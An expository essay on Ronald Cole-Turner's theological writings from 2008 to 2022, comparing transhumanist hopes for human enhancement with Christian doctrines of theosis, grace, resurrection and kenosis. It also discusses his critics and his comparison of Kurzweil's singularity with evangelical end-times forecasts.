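# Ronald Cole-Turner on Transhumanism, Technology and Christian Hope

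## Who is Ronald Cole-Turner, and what question do the essays ask?

Ronald Cole-Turner (born 1948) is a Protestant theologian who writes about what new technologies mean for Christian beliefs about human beings. For the last fifteen years of his career at Pittsburgh Theological Seminary, his main subject was transhumanism, the movement to use technology to overcome human constraints such as ageing, death and limited intelligence. Christians also expect humans to pass beyond their present limits, but they expect God to bring this about. In essays from 2008 to 2022, Cole-Turner compares the two hopes and asks whether a Christian can see technology as one of the means God uses.

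Cole-Turner earned his doctorate at Princeton Theological Seminary and is an ordained minister of the United Church of Christ. He joined Pittsburgh Theological Seminary in 1996 and held its H. Parker Sharp chair in theology and ethics. He retired with emeritus status at the end of the autumn semester of 2021. By then he had written or edited eight books and written a popular baptism hymn.

Cole-Turner spent his first decade at the seminary working on genetics, biotechnology and cloning. He coedited *God and the Embryo*, on religious responses to stem cells and cloning, and edited *Design and Destiny* (2008), in which Jewish and Christian writers discuss germline modification, meaning genetic changes that a person's descendants inherit. This work is closely related to transhumanism because gene editing can be used for enhancement, which raises a capacity above its normal level, as well as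 for therapy, which restores a capacity to that level. In *Technology and Eschatology* (2008), Cole-Turner puts genetic modification, including germline enhancement, first in his list of the technologies that transhumanists are counting on.

Around 2006, according to the seminary's profile of his career in faith and science, Cole-Turner turned to the question of whether Christians can tell a single story of humanity, from its origins to its destiny, that is faithful to their own tradition and also to evolutionary science and the newest technology. The profile's writer admits that he "has not definitively cracked the case". Cole-Turner reports that the work strengthened his belief in the ancient creeds. This might surprise readers of the essays, since he ends the 2008 paper by suggesting that God and creation change each other, an idea that would have alarmed most of the people who wrote the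 creeds. He has since moved on to religious experience, most recently in *Psychedelics and Christian Faith* (2025), so the transhumanism essays now look largely complete as a body of work.

### What transhumanists want

*The Transhumanist Declaration* is the nearest thing the movement has to a creed. Baily, Sandberg and colleagues drafted it in 1998, others revised it over the years, and the board of the organisation Humanity+ adopted a version in March 2009. In the 2002 text, which Cole-Turner quotes in *Technology and Eschatology*, the drafters foresee "redesigning the human condition", by which they mean ageing, the limits of human and artificial intellects, "unchosen psychology", suffering and confinement to Earth. In the later wording they only "envision the possibility of broadening human potential", though they want to overcome much the same limits. Cole-Turner began by answering the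 bolder 2002 version.

He pairs it with a passage by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, one of the Declaration's drafters. In *Transhumanist Values* Bostrom writes that transhumanists see human nature as "a work-in-progress, a half-baked beginning", which people can learn to reshape. Bostrom thinks evolution need not stop with present humanity, and he hopes that science and other rational means will eventually let people become posthumans, beings with vastly greater capacities than humans now have. The options he names include a much longer healthy life, the end of disease, space colonies and superintelligent machines, as well as better institutions and psychological techniques.

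The essays ask what all this reshaping should lead to. In *Technology and Eschatology*, Cole-Turner points out that transhumanists commit themselves to a process without naming a final state. This is partly because the technologies are young and nobody can predict their full effect, and partly for philosophical reasons. He cites James Hughes, a transhumanist writer, who reports that most transhumanists consider the universe impersonal and purposeless. In such a universe, technology has only the purposes people give it. Transhumanists therefore usually define enhancement procedurally, as whatever an individual wants and freely chooses. Cole-Turner notes that this definition becomes awkward when parents choose for a child they have not yet conceived.

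Hughes is describing secular transhumanism, whose adherents expect the change to come from human effort and technology alone. Cole-Turner came to defend Christian transhumanism, which holds that going beyond present humanity is a Christian hope and that technology may have a part in it under God. He often calls either one simply "transhumanism", which makes some of his sentences look more contradictory than they are.

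### The Christian terms

The theological argument relies mostly on five terms. Eschatology is Christian teaching about the final state of humanity and the universe. All of Cole-Turner's comparisons belong to this branch of doctrine.

Grace is God's undeserved goodness. In *Going beyond the human*, one of the 2015 articles, Cole-Turner defines it as the goodness of a God "who gives life and wholeness to the creation". This is broader than the forgiveness of sins, which many Protestants think of first. The broader definition is useful to him because if grace sustains and completes the whole created world, it can at least in principle reach people through things they make.

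Sanctification is God's gradual work of making a person holy during this life. Glorification comes at the end and takes humans beyond any earlier state, whereas redemption restores what they lost when they turned away from God. Theosis (also called deification or divinization) is the doctrine that humans are destined to share in God's nature while remaining creatures. The Romanian theologian Dumitru Staniloae, whom Cole-Turner quotes in *Technology and Eschatology*, calls it the greatest possible union with God and insists that the human being does not dissolve into God.

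Theosis is strongest in Eastern Christianity. Western Christians have mostly thought of salvation as a moral change, in which God forgives sins and people gradually live better lives, whereas Eastern theologians held that human nature itself must change, including its mortality. Cole-Turner calls these "only tendencies and not major divisions". Still, the choice of doctrine shapes his comparison, because a transhumanist who wants to abolish ageing has more to discuss with someone who expects an immortal nature than with someone who only hopes to become a better person.

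### The essays from 2008 to 2022

Cole-Turner wrote *Technology and Eschatology* for a conference of the Metanexus Institute, on whose academic board he sat. In it he takes theosis as the Christian goal and asks only what parallels one can find in transhumanist proposals. He claimed more in the conference abstract, where he wrote that theology and technology "actually need each other" and that bringing them together might yield "a new form of technological spirituality". In the paper itself he says only that Christianity may have a legitimate "transhumanist wing", a phrase he borrows from Hughes.

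The edited book *Transhumanism and Transcendence* followed in 2011. In 2012, in the journal *Zygon*, Cole-Turner wrote about American bestsellers instead of early theologians. He compared the end-times forecasts of the evangelical writer Hal Lindsey and the milder views of Rick Warren and Rob Bell with the inventor Ray Kurzweil's forecast of the singularity, a period in which greater-than-human intelligence makes technological change too fast to foresee or control.

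In 2015, Cole-Turner published two articles titled *Going beyond the Human* within months of each other. The abstract of the seven-page article, in the journal *Dialog*, begins, "Transhumanism is a Christian concept". He argues there that today's transhumanists have secularized the promise of theosis by adding evolution and technological progress, and that Christians should critically take the idea back. In the longer article, in *Theology and Science*, he asks whether the transhumanists' version is acceptable to Christian theology, and answers, "No, at least not in its usual form."

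Cole-Turner did not change his mind between issues, though the two abstracts alone might suggest he did. The Christian concept is Christian transhumanism, and the version he rejects is the secular one, because its adherents name technology as the cause of the change where Christians name grace. He then asks what he calls the core question: may Christian theology see technology as contributing in any way to the future that God has in store? He says yes, provided that Christians credit all of it to God. This question is bigger than the one he asked in 2008, because two hopes can be similar without either affecting how the other is fulfilled.

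In *Christian Transhumanism* (2017), a chapter in a volume on religion and human enhancement, Cole-Turner claims that enhancement "lies at the heart of Christianity". He traces the word "transhumanism" to Dante and discusses moral and mental enhancement, individual immortality, and the transformation of the cosmos. He also claims that Christian transhumanism is more profound than the secular version because Christians renounce self-enhancement to serve God's purposes. It is not obvious how enhancement can be at the heart of a faith whose followers renounce enhancing themselves, and much in the later essays depends on that tension.

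Those later essays are *Theosis and Human Enhancement* (2018), in *Theology and Science*, and *Techne and Teleios* (2022), in *Christian Bioethics*. In 2018 Cole-Turner also coedited *Christian Perspectives on Transhumanism and the Church* with Steve Donaldson, a computer scientist at Samford University. By this stage he is asking what the comparison means in practice. The 2018 essay is about Christians who are supposed to live out theosis in a society full of enhancement technology. In the 2022 essay he returns to the missing goal he had noticed in the transhumanist documents and asks whether theologians can supply one by defining human perfection. He concludes that they can't and shouldn't try, since the human goal lies in a relationship with God and no list of human attributes can define it.

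In *The Pilgrim's Progress or Regress* (2024), Kimbell Kornu, a physician who rejects all forms of transhumanism, reads the *Theology and Science* articles together with the 2022 essay and calls Cole-Turner a "cautious yet optimistic interpreter". That seems about right for the essays as a whole, which are most optimistic in 2008 and 2015 and most cautious in 2018.

### The 2011 book and its readers

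*Transhumanism and Transcendence* has thirteen chapters. Cole-Turner wrote the first and the last, and eleven other theologians wrote the rest. Some were established scholars and some were still finishing doctorates on the subject. Michael Burdett and David Grumett look for Christian forerunners of transhumanism, chiefly the Jesuit palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin. Most of the others address a single issue, such as dignity, sin, cyborgs, gender, animals, lifespan or the control of emotions. Brent Waters and Gerald McKenny then compare Christianity and transhumanism more generally.

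The essayists disagree about how far enhancement may go, as Cole-Turner acknowledges. Filip Bardziński (2015), in *Between Bioconservatism and transhumanism*, describes the range of views most fully. Karen Lebacqz, at the permissive end, argues that "Redemption trumps Creation and Fall" because the Bible promises a world without pain or death, which gives Christians reason to welcome technology that reduces both. Ted Peters accepts interventions for a long and healthy life, but thinks transhumanists badly underestimate sin, which people would carry into any improved condition. Todd Daly is warier still. Following the Swiss theologian Karl Barth, he treats discontent with the present human lifespan as a symptom of disorder between body and soul. Waters rejects the transhumanist scheme of salvation outright and likens it to two ancient heresies, the Manichean contempt for the body and the Pelagian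 belief that humans can perfect themselves.

Bardziński introduces the book as a collection of voices in favour of enhancement and transhumanism, which is hard to reconcile with those summaries. Kyle Hubbard, reviewing *Transhumanism and Transcendence* for *Christian Scholar's Review*, describes it better. He says most of the contributors are critical but share with transhumanists the desire for transcendence, or passing beyond the present limits of human life. Hubbard finds two of the most favourable chapters among the weakest. He objects that Burdett claims a Christian tradition of openness to enhancement from three unconnected outliers, and that Lebacqz moves from the raising of Lazarus and the vision of a new earth straight to technology, with no ethical argument about which enhancements people should accept now. The objection to Lebacqz is strong because Cole-Turner also reasons from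 the promised future to present technology, and he needs to supply the same missing argument.

Alex Carr, who reviewed the book from a conservative Protestant perspective in 2015, praises the contributors for trying to understand transhumanists, but objects that all of them accept evolution and that Lebacqz's principle separates the Genesis account of creation from the question of enhancement. Carr would also have liked a whole chapter on idolatry.

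Cole-Turner gave his sharpest explanation of why Christians should care about transhumanism outside the book, in a blog post of 18 November 2011, *New Book on "Transhumanism and Transcendence"*. He states the challenge as "Religion promises but technology delivers, so who needs religion anymore?" Christians offer the hope of some form of life beyond the present one, while researchers treat ageing as a problem and try to slow it. He says that whether they will succeed is debatable and beside the point. He wants to know where people place their hopes, and what form of life they are hoping for. He worries that technology may teach people "to settle for too little".

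This reply is neat, but it gives up a substantial objection, that technology has not ended ageing and may never do so. Cole-Turner must then show that even complete technical success would fall short of what Christians hope for, and to do that he must explain what the better hope is.

Hubbard thinks the book's introduction explains too little of what transhumanism is, and sends readers to Bostrom's list of frequently asked questions first. Hubbard also thinks Cole-Turner does too little to persuade Christians that the movement deserves attention, when it has only a few thousand adherents and no role for God. The only reason Hubbard finds in the introduction is that transhumanists force Christians to ask "uncomfortable questions about our deepest desires".

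Self-declared transhumanists number only a few thousand, but that is a poor measure of the challenge as the blog post frames it. The publisher's description of the book starts with athletes on drugs, cosmetic surgery and the millions of men who take Viagra, very few of whom have probably read the Declaration. Cole-Turner made this argument himself seven years later in *Theosis and Human Enhancement*, where he warns that the widespread use of enhancement technologies creates its own expectations, which may distort what ordinary Christians understand by theosis.

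## What does Cole-Turner think Christianity and transhumanism share?

Cole-Turner thinks Christians and transhumanists agree that humanity is unfinished. In one of the 2015 articles, he writes that the Christian scriptures are full of texts about human transformation, so he finds it surprising that Christians have "bought into the notion of humanity as a fixed species". A Christian transhumanist website reprints the passage in *Quotes on Christianity & Transhumanism*, along with another in which he thanks transhumanists for "picking up a word we were not using, electrifying it" and handing it back to Christians as questions.

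### Dante's word

Cole-Turner traces the word to Dante. In the first canto of the *Paradiso*, which dates from about 1320, the poet is about to rise through the heavens with his guide, Beatrice. As he gazes at her, he feels himself changing and invents a verb for it, *trasumanar*, to pass beyond the human. Because words cannot convey the change, he gives the example of Glaucus, a fisherman in Greek myth who ate a herb and became a sea god. He offers it to readers to whom grace will one day give the experience.

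Kornu reports in *The Pilgrim's Progress or Regress* that Cole-Turner takes the verb to describe the great change that awaits humans on their way from grace to glory, a change God made possible by becoming human in Christ. In this original sense, transhumanism is the same as theosis, so Cole-Turner opens the *Dialog* article by calling it a Christian concept and says that today's transhumanists secularized it. The notes to a podcast interview, *Ron Cole-Turner & The Theology of Transformation* (Redding and Cole-Turner, 2017), also mention Dante's final guide, the abbot Bernard of Clairvaux, as someone who personified looking beyond the human.

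In the 2017 chapter, Cole-Turner says that "transhumanism" first arises in Dante, but Dante coined a verb, and the modern noun appeared some six centuries later. Dard and Moatti (2016), in *Aux origines du mot 'transhumanisme'*, find it in a lecture that the French engineer Jean Coutrot gave on 28 May 1939. Coutrot hoped that a mathematical science of man would help people understand humanity's further evolution. A year later, the Canadian essayist W. D. Lighthall wrote of transhumanism in Saint Paul, meaning the human capacity to go beyond the human condition to meet God. The biologist Julian Huxley, who usually gets credit for the word, used it in a 1951 lecture.

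Huxley may have picked up the word "transhumanism" from Lighthall or from Coutrot, a friend of his brother Aldous, or Coutrot may have got it from the Huxleys. Dard and Moatti doubt that anyone will settle the matter. *From the «transhumanism» to the «trasumanar». Dante and the recuperation of Philosophy* (2023) states flatly that Dante's verb inspired Huxley's noun. Cole-Turner would want that answer, but it is only one of the possible origins.

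If Coutrot was the source of the modern word, it began with a secular planner and was not a secularized religious term. That would weaken the claim about the word more than the claim about the idea. Coutrot said in 1938 that he was deeply marked by the parallels between his own texts and those of the Jesuit Teilhard de Chardin, and Huxley later wrote the preface to the English translation of Teilhard's main book. According to Dard and Moatti, religious and secular versions of the idea coexisted easily until the 1960s, and the border between them is hard to draw. This looks more like borrowing in both directions than secular copying of a Christian original. Cole-Turner doesn't need the etymology, though, since theosis is much older than Dante.

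Dante's verb can also support the opposite argument. Darlington-Bell (2025), in *Dante Against the "Transhumanists"*, reads it as a rebuke to Huxley and the transhumanist philosopher David Pearce, because Dante makes transcendence depend on divine grace and they make it depend on technology. The evidence is Dante's use of the myths of Glaucus and of Marsyas, a satyr whom the god Apollo flayed. Marsyas fits the argument well, since he plainly does nothing to bring about his own change. Glaucus fits it less well because he becomes a god by eating something, and a Christian who thinks God can work through material things might welcome that example.

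Darlington-Bell accuses present-day transhumanists of misappropriating Dante and proposes a different heir, the filmmaker Pier Paolo Pasolini, who looked for transcendence in collective political struggle. Cole-Turner would largely accept the accusation, but he disagrees about the remedy because he wants to reclaim the word for a Christian hope in which technology may have a place. Dante's poem doesn't settle their disagreement, but it shows that a medieval Christian could expect to become more than human and consider that expectation orthodox.

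### How theosis changes human nature

The fuller case is in *Technology and Eschatology*, where Cole-Turner goes through three early theologians.

In the second century, Irenaeus of Lyon took the biblical statement that God made humans in his image to be about the whole species rather than a property such as reason. On Cole-Turner's reading, Irenaeus thought the first humans were immature, "almost adolescent", and that the risen Christ completes them. The completed humans will have left behind immorality, ignorance and "most of all mortality". Transhumanists also want to be rid of ignorance and mortality, so both they and Christians hope for a change in what people are as well as in how well they behave.

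Gregory of Nyssa, writing in the fourth century, thought that human nature had changed. God created it immortal and rich in understanding, but after Adam and Eve disobeyed, God clothed them in the "garments of skin" described in Genesis. Gregory read the garments as an allegory for the mortality and irrationality that humans then took on, because the skins came from dead animals that lacked human intelligence. Later interpreters extended the allegory to nearly all of ordinary life, including farming, politics, the arts and the sciences. Cole-Turner concludes that science and invention are divine gifts, because God gave humans the skills to relieve hunger, disease and ageing together with those afflictions.

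This is the only place in his account of the early theologians where technology itself appears, and it supports medicine better than enhancement. The skills make life in the garments more bearable, but nobody in the story uses them to take the garments off.

Cole-Turner also notices that Gregory does not settle whether the fall changed human nature or merely covered it up. If the fall only covered it, salvation uncovers something that was there all along, and human nature has in a sense been static since creation. Cole-Turner's thesis depends on the fall having changed human nature, but he does not answer the question. In the abstract of *Technology and Eschatology* he says that human nature changes over time "yet is persistently 'human'", which leaves it unclear how much human nature can change and still be human.

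For Augustine of Hippo, who died in 430, the main problem is the self. People deceive themselves until they no longer know who they are, and grace slowly brings their will and actions back together, a process that ends only at the resurrection. Cole-Turner describes this as a process of self-discovery "but not one of self-help". Augustine's saints become godlike by submitting to God's will, whereas for the Eastern theologians people do so by sharing in God's nature. Modern Christian and transhumanist hopes both rely on Augustine's view of history as a line of unrepeatable events leading to a goal, rather than a cycle.

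Much of the later difference between East and West follows from this. When Western Protestants recovered an interest in perfection, beginning with John Wesley in the 1700s, they meant moral perfection. Cole-Turner sees an echo of their optimism in secular efforts to reform government and education, and in eugenics, all of which aimed to improve how people behave and perform. Eastern theologians went on teaching that human nature itself must change. Western Christians who object to transhumanism because it would alter human nature may therefore be defending a Western habit more than a Christian doctrine. Eugenics also shows that the Western approach had its own dangers.

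Cole-Turner puts these ideas in a sequence. The fall damages human life, redemption restores it and theosis transfigures it. He admits that modern science has made a recent creation and a historical fall "no longer credible", but says theologians can keep the idea of a changing humanity by thinking of evolution. Much of his argument depends on this substitution, which is easy to miss. The early theologians believed that human nature changed because its relationship with God changed, whereas biologists think species change through inherited variation and selection. These are separate reasons for denying that humanity is a fixed species, and neither implies that people may change it themselves.

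Even Kornu, who rejects every kind of transhumanism, accepts this similarity. He points out in *The Pilgrim's Progress or Regress* that earlier thinkers regarded human changeability as a curse, but Gregory saw it as an opportunity, because a being that can change can improve. Kornu concedes that this "could easily be a transhumanist idea", but he objects to what transhumanists want to become.

Cole-Turner finds a similar pattern in bioethics, where therapy corresponds to redemption and enhancement to glorification. In a passage accompanying the podcast notes, Redding and Cole-Turner call the distinction between therapy and enhancement similar to the theological one, "and perhaps related historically". Someone who accepts restoration but opposes enhancement would need to explain why God's plans go beyond restoration.

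Some transhumanists use religious language. In *Technology and Eschatology*, Cole-Turner quotes the philosopher Mark Walker, who repeats the old perfectionist advice to become "as godlike as possible". He also quotes Ray Kurzweil, who expects the universe to wake up once intelligence has filled it and finds this "about as close to God as I can imagine". Christians and transhumanists both place godlikeness in a future very different from the present, though they may not mean the same thing by a god.

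### Hart's two gods

The Eastern Orthodox theologian David Bentley Hart is sure that Christianity and transhumanism share no common ground. His objection matters more than most because he believes in theosis and agrees that becoming a god is a proper aim for Christians. In *The Anti-Theology of the Body*, an essay on the theology of Pope John Paul II, Hart (2005) concludes that "there can be no fruitful commerce" or even debate between the two visions, and that people can move from one to the other only by converting to Christianity or giving it up.

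His reason, which Cole-Turner quotes in *Technology and Eschatology*, concerns where divine humanity is found. For John Paul, it is a glory already hidden in every person, including those a eugenicist would call defective. It is not a quality of some future posthuman race for whose sake people may sacrifice the good of those alive now. Hart thinks transhumanists worship a different god, one with "a limitless appetite for sacrifice", and that a society that takes up embryonic stem cell research and cloning has already begun to invite that god in.

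Cole-Turner replies that Hart's views are "perhaps a bit overstated". His counterexample is the Mormon Transhumanist Association, whose members affirm that scientific knowledge and technological power are among the means God has ordained for raising people to a higher state. But he concedes that such believers will probably remain a minority among Mormons and among Christians. He also quotes the philosopher Michael Zimmerman, who finds the godlike posthuman impossible to reconcile with orthodox Christianity, and considers this view a good guide to what the religious public will think.

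This reply is weak because the Mormon group proves only that some people hold both hopes, and Hart could answer that people often hold incompatible beliefs. Cole-Turner is right only that two parties who both want humans to become godlike have at least something to discuss, so Hart's ban on conversation goes too far. The point about sacrifice still stands. Irenaeus also put the completion of humanity in the future, but he expected the resurrection to include people who had already died. A future technology that ends ageing will do nothing for anyone who died before it arrived, and Cole-Turner's 2008 comparison does not address that difference.

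### The singularity and the rapture

Four years later, Cole-Turner looked for similarities in popular evangelical writing. *The Singularity and the Rapture* (Cole-Turner, 2012) compares Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* with *The Late Great Planet Earth*, which Hal Lindsey wrote with Carole Carlson in 1970. The rapture is the moment when Lindsey expects Christ to suddenly take living believers up from the earth. Cole-Turner adds Rick Warren and Rob Bell for contrast. He chose the three evangelicals for their influence. Their combined sales may exceed 100 million copies, so their books are a better guide to what American Protestants believe than Gregory of Nyssa's work is.

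He asks what will change, what will cause it and in what stages it will come.

Lindsey and Kurzweil both expect the physical universe to change. Lindsey thinks Christ will loosen the atoms of the galaxy and put them back together as a new heaven and earth, where believers will have bodies that don't age and apparently don't gain weight. Kurzweil thinks intelligence will spread out from Earth and reorganize matter and energy to compute as efficiently as possible, eventually making all "dumb" matter intelligent.

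Warren expects much less to happen to human nature. He writes that Christians are works in progress, which is almost exactly Bostrom's phrase for human nature, but it is their character that he wants to see finished. He calls the idea that people can become gods Satan's oldest temptation, and says God wants people to be godly instead. Since one of America's most popular pastors considers the doctrine on which Cole-Turner based the comparison in 2008 a lie, what Christianity shares with transhumanism depends a good deal on which Christians one asks.

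Bell is closer to Cole-Turner. He expects God to rescue and renew this world, not replace it, and thinks people will need new, imperishable bodies as well as better hearts.

Lindsey and Kurzweil disagree most sharply about what causes the world's transformation. Lindsey believes that only God can save the world and that technology makes things worse by magnifying human brokenness, most obviously through nuclear weapons. Kurzweil considers technology decisive. But Cole-Turner warns against overstating the contrast, because humans also hand over control in Kurzweil's account. They build the technology that leads to the singularity, and then a superhuman intelligence does the rest. In both stories, a power greater than humanity remakes the cosmos. Unlike Lindsey's God, who is there from the beginning, Kurzweil's godlike intelligence arrives at the end and is as much a product of the process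 as its cause.

Cole-Turner is inconsistent about Bell. He first says Bell sees humans as God's partners, with a limited but important part in the transformation. By the end of the article, he groups Bell with Warren and says both think human choices decide only personal destinies. The first reading fits the passages Cole-Turner quotes much better. It would also have given him a popular evangelical precedent for his 2015 argument that human work can contribute to what God is doing.

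The stages that Lindsey and Kurzweil describe are almost comically similar. Lindsey begins with the rapture. Seven years of tribulation follow, at first prosperous and then catastrophic, until Christ returns and reigns for a thousand years. After a last rebellion, God remakes the universe. For Kurzweil, technology accelerates, people upload the contents of their minds to computers, and the singularity arrives at the end of the fifth of six cosmic epochs. Intelligence then fills its own region of space and finally the whole universe, after which it may create or colonize others. Kurzweil also mentions speculation that advanced civilizations leave this universe for one they have made, which reminds Cole-Turner of the rapture.

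He suggests two explanations for the likeness without choosing between them. Centuries of religion may have produced a culture of "perpetual discontent and expectation", and technologists grew up in it like everyone else. Or the technologists may be inventing a new religion, with a god who comes into existence last. The first explanation seems more likely for most technologists, and it fits his remark in 2008 that the technological vision developed largely in a theological setting.

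### Deadlines, and whether anyone needs humans

Lindsey and Kurzweil also both promised results within a generation. Lindsey counted about forty years from the founding of Israel in 1948, so his deadline passed around 1988. The first Christians also expected the dead to rise within a few decades, and when that did not happen, they kept their faith and revised the timetable. Cole-Turner regards Warren's refusal to speculate about dates as another such revision, and suspects that believers in the singularity may have to revise their timetable too.

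Besides giving a date, both men saw signs that the countdown had already begun, Lindsey in the political crises of the Middle East and Kurzweil in the accelerating pace of technology.

The most relevant forecast here came from Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, who predicted in a 1993 talk that greater-than-human intelligence would exist within about thirty years, and no later than 2030. As of late 2026, the thirty years have passed, but 2030 is still ahead. Vinge took the mechanism from the computer scientist Irving John Good, who had argued in the 1960s that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. It would design a superior successor, which would do the same, and human intelligence would soon be far behind.

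Cole-Turner credits Vinge with seeing early that such machines could be dangerous. Good had called the first such machine the last invention that people would need to make. Vinge replied that people could not use it as a tool, any more than a rabbit or a chimpanzee can use a person. Cole-Turner considers Vinge the most obvious secular counterpart to Lindsey, because in both accounts the superhuman powers may be hostile. He finds science fiction about warring superhuman civilizations even closer to Lindsey. Kurzweil, who trusts that the growth of intelligence is good, has more in common with Bell, who wrote *Love Wins*.

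Cole-Turner then asks whether a superhuman intelligence would still need humans, or even transhumans. Kurzweil calls the intelligence that will fill the universe "ours", but Cole-Turner wonders whether it would still be ours, or whether people would merely have been its "launch vehicle, no longer needed or wanted". He doesn't answer the question, which is harder for Kurzweil than for Lindsey. Lindsey's believers do almost nothing to bring about the end of the world, but they live to enjoy the new one. Kurzweil's humans start the whole process, yet they have no assured place in the result unless uploading works as he hopes.

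## Where does Cole-Turner see a real conflict?

Cole-Turner thinks Christians and secular transhumanists disagree about what brings about the transformation, what it does to the self, and whether longer and more capable lives are the right thing to hope for. Some critics overlook this disagreement. For example, a writer at Mind Matters (2022), a news site about natural and artificial intelligence, counts him among the Christians who use their theology to advance the transhumanist goal. But even the 2017 chapter ends with a critique of secular transhumanism.

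### Technology or grace

Cole-Turner holds that the change comes from grace rather than technology, but it takes some argument to see why the cause should matter. A patient recovers just as fully whether or not the doctor thinks God was involved, and someone who wanted only an end to ageing would have no reason to care what caused it.

Where Cole-Turner sees a conflict depends on what Christians hope to receive. Labrecque (2010), in *In Saecula Saeculorum*, a doctoral thesis on Catholic ethics and life extension, quotes a 2009 chapter in which Cole-Turner says the essential feature of the Christian transformation is "a renewed relationship with God" and not longevity. A relationship with God requires God to take part. Menacho and Puig-Puig (2025) develop this point in *In Tech We Trust?*, an article in *Zygon*. They say salvation consists of sharing in God's own life of love. Nobody can obtain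 that by technique, because love cannot be compelled, even between people, and not because God jealously guards a monopoly on salvation.

This is a good argument if salvation is what they say it is, but it covers only the relationship. Christians also hope for a body that doesn't age or die, and the argument doesn't show that technology couldn't supply one.

Secular transhumanists think technology works alone. Cole-Turner agrees that it works but denies that it works alone. A Christian and a transhumanist could therefore develop the same drug and agree about every result, but they would disagree about whether to thank God for it, and probably about how much to expect from it. In a 2006 conference paper that Labrecque also quotes, Cole-Turner says that even if religion cannot save people from technology, it can "humble our efforts to save ourselves through technology".

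### Emptying the self

In *Theosis and Human Enhancement*, Cole-Turner concludes that theosis, or becoming like God, is "a call to empty the self, not to expand it", while enhancement technologies tend to draw on the desire to expand it. He uses the idea of kenosis, Greek for emptying, to correct the natural assumption that becoming like God means becoming powerful. Christians take this idea from Paul's letter to the Philippians, in which Christ gives up divine power, becomes a servant and accepts death on a cross. If Christ shows what God is like, then becoming like God means learning to give oneself away as Christ did.

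Christians and transhumanists mean different things by "a god". Menacho and Puig-Puig compare the transhumanist version to the Greek gods, who were immortal, powerful and often badly behaved. They suggest that a pantheon of Marvel superheroes would express it well, though they admit that this is a caricature.

Cole-Turner had already come close to this position in the 2009 chapter. He wrote that technology offers people what most of them think they want, including youthful bodies and greater mental ability, while Christianity invites them "to give up life itself, as the one condition for real life". The line echoes Jesus's teaching that those who lose their lives will find them.

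It also eases the tension in the 2017 chapter between putting enhancement at the heart of Christianity and renouncing self-enhancement. Cole-Turner can consistently hold that God enhances people who are not trying to enhance themselves. But "self-enhancement" could mean enhancement *by* oneself or enhancement *for* oneself, and one can happen without the other. A nurse who takes a stimulant to stay alert for her patients enhances herself, but she does it for them. King Hezekiah of Judah, one of the biblical cases Labrecque finds in Cole-Turner's work, relied entirely on God, but for something he wanted for himself. When he was dying he begged God to spare him, and God gave him fifteen more years. The nurse is the worrying case if the trouble is relying on technology, but Hezekiah is if the trouble is self-centredness.

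### Are transhumanists more selfish than Christians?

The leading transhumanists do not sound especially selfish. Hughes (2007), in *H+ and Religion*, lists the values that Bostrom proposed in 2002. The core value is the opportunity to explore transhuman and posthuman life, and one of its three basic conditions is "wide access". In a passage Labrecque quotes, Bostrom says that a society troubled by inequality should raise progressive taxes and let social security cover genetic enhancements, rather than ban enhancements.

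Bostrom's case against ageing is also a moral one. In *Life-Extension in Transhumanist and Christian perspectives*, Daly (2005) retells Bostrom's fable of a dragon, representing ageing, that eats people every day. Each night a train carries the oldest people to the dragon, and sages explain that finitude is a blessing. Eventually the king approves an enormous project to build a missile, which kills the dragon. Bostrom calls the search for a cure for ageing an "urgent, screaming moral imperative", which suggests that he is not concerned only with his own survival.

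A letter to Mother Nature by the transhumanist philosopher Max More is better evidence for Cole-Turner's view. Mercer and Trothen (2020) print extracts from it in *Transhumanism, the Posthuman, and the Religions*. More proposes seven amendments to the human constitution and wants transhumanists to pursue excellence "according to our own values". He does care about other people, but he expects relationships and cultures of unprecedented richness and responsibility to come through changes to individuals first. Menacho and Puig-Puig see the same order of priorities across the movement. They say its members tend to assume that technological advances will shape the community naturally.

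On this evidence, the charge of self-centredness is unfair to Bostrom and only partly fair to More. It better fits the consumer market, which is closer to what Cole-Turner was criticising in 2018. But kenosis involves more than concern for others. Cole-Turner would disagree even with the most generous transhumanist, who wants everybody to have a larger self, because he doesn't think anyone's deepest good lies in having one.

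Christians' hope for eternal life also probably involves some self-interest. Daly quotes a letter in which the philosopher René Descartes says he does not fear death because human souls are born for joys much greater than those of this world. In the nineteenth century, American revivalists and health reformers presented even a long earthly life as a reward for good behaviour. Paul called dying "gain". Individual immortality is one of the three main themes of Cole-Turner's own 2017 chapter.

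His line about giving up life raises the same difficulty. If giving up life is the condition for real life, a shrewd egoist has good reason to do it. Cole-Turner could reply that real life is a life of self-giving love, which an egoist would not enjoy and could not enter out of self-interest. That seems right to the extent that the reward is of that kind. But the believer still gains by it, so Christians renounce only the right to decide for themselves what the gain will be.

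### Moral enhancement and sanctification

Of the changes Cole-Turner compares in 2017, moral and mental enhancement is where Christians and transhumanists seem most alike. Bostrom, as Labrecque quotes him, hopes posthumans will be able to avoid feeling hateful or irritated about petty things and will have a greater capacity for love. He says the value of being human comes from qualities such as compassion and "the wish to be a better person", and many Christians pray for much the same things.

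Moral enhancement usually means using drugs, genetic changes or brain stimulation to strengthen dispositions such as empathy or self-control. Sanctification can also strengthen some of these dispositions, but God does it, and the aim is for a person's will to agree with God's. The difference is clearest with self-control, because a drug that strengthened it would help people carry out whatever plans they already had, including cruel ones, whereas sanctification would change the plans.

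A drug that increased empathy would be a harder case for Cole-Turner. Suppose it reliably made people more willing to make sacrifices for strangers. Taking it for that reason would mean using technology to become less self-centred, which looks a lot like kenosis. Cole-Turner could not object that the drug expands the self, though he could object if the person gave it all the credit. Since he thinks God can work through technology, he would have to allow that taking the drug might be part of someone's sanctification. The case is hypothetical for now, and Menacho and Puig-Puig doubt that any technology available now or soon could improve people's morals significantly.

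Greater intelligence troubles Cole-Turner less. Peters (2024) argues in *Christian Transhumanism and Transhumanist Christianity* that knowledge does not cure sin, and that enhancing the abilities of malevolent people would only increase destruction. Bostrom himself supplies a premise for this argument in his thesis, cited by Menacho and Puig-Puig, that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. He proposed it with artificial agents in mind, but if it also holds for people, making them cleverer will not by itself make them want better things.

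### Longer life and resurrection

Cole-Turner's worry that people may settle for too little is easiest to understand in the case of death. In *New Book on "Transhumanism and Transcendence"*, he asks whether getting past the limits of biology is "the truest and highest form of human transcendence". He returned to the subject in a later talk about what resurrection can mean when some people see ageing and death as engineering challenges, according to McCormick Theological Seminary's notice for it, *Who Needs a Resurrection When We Have Technology?*

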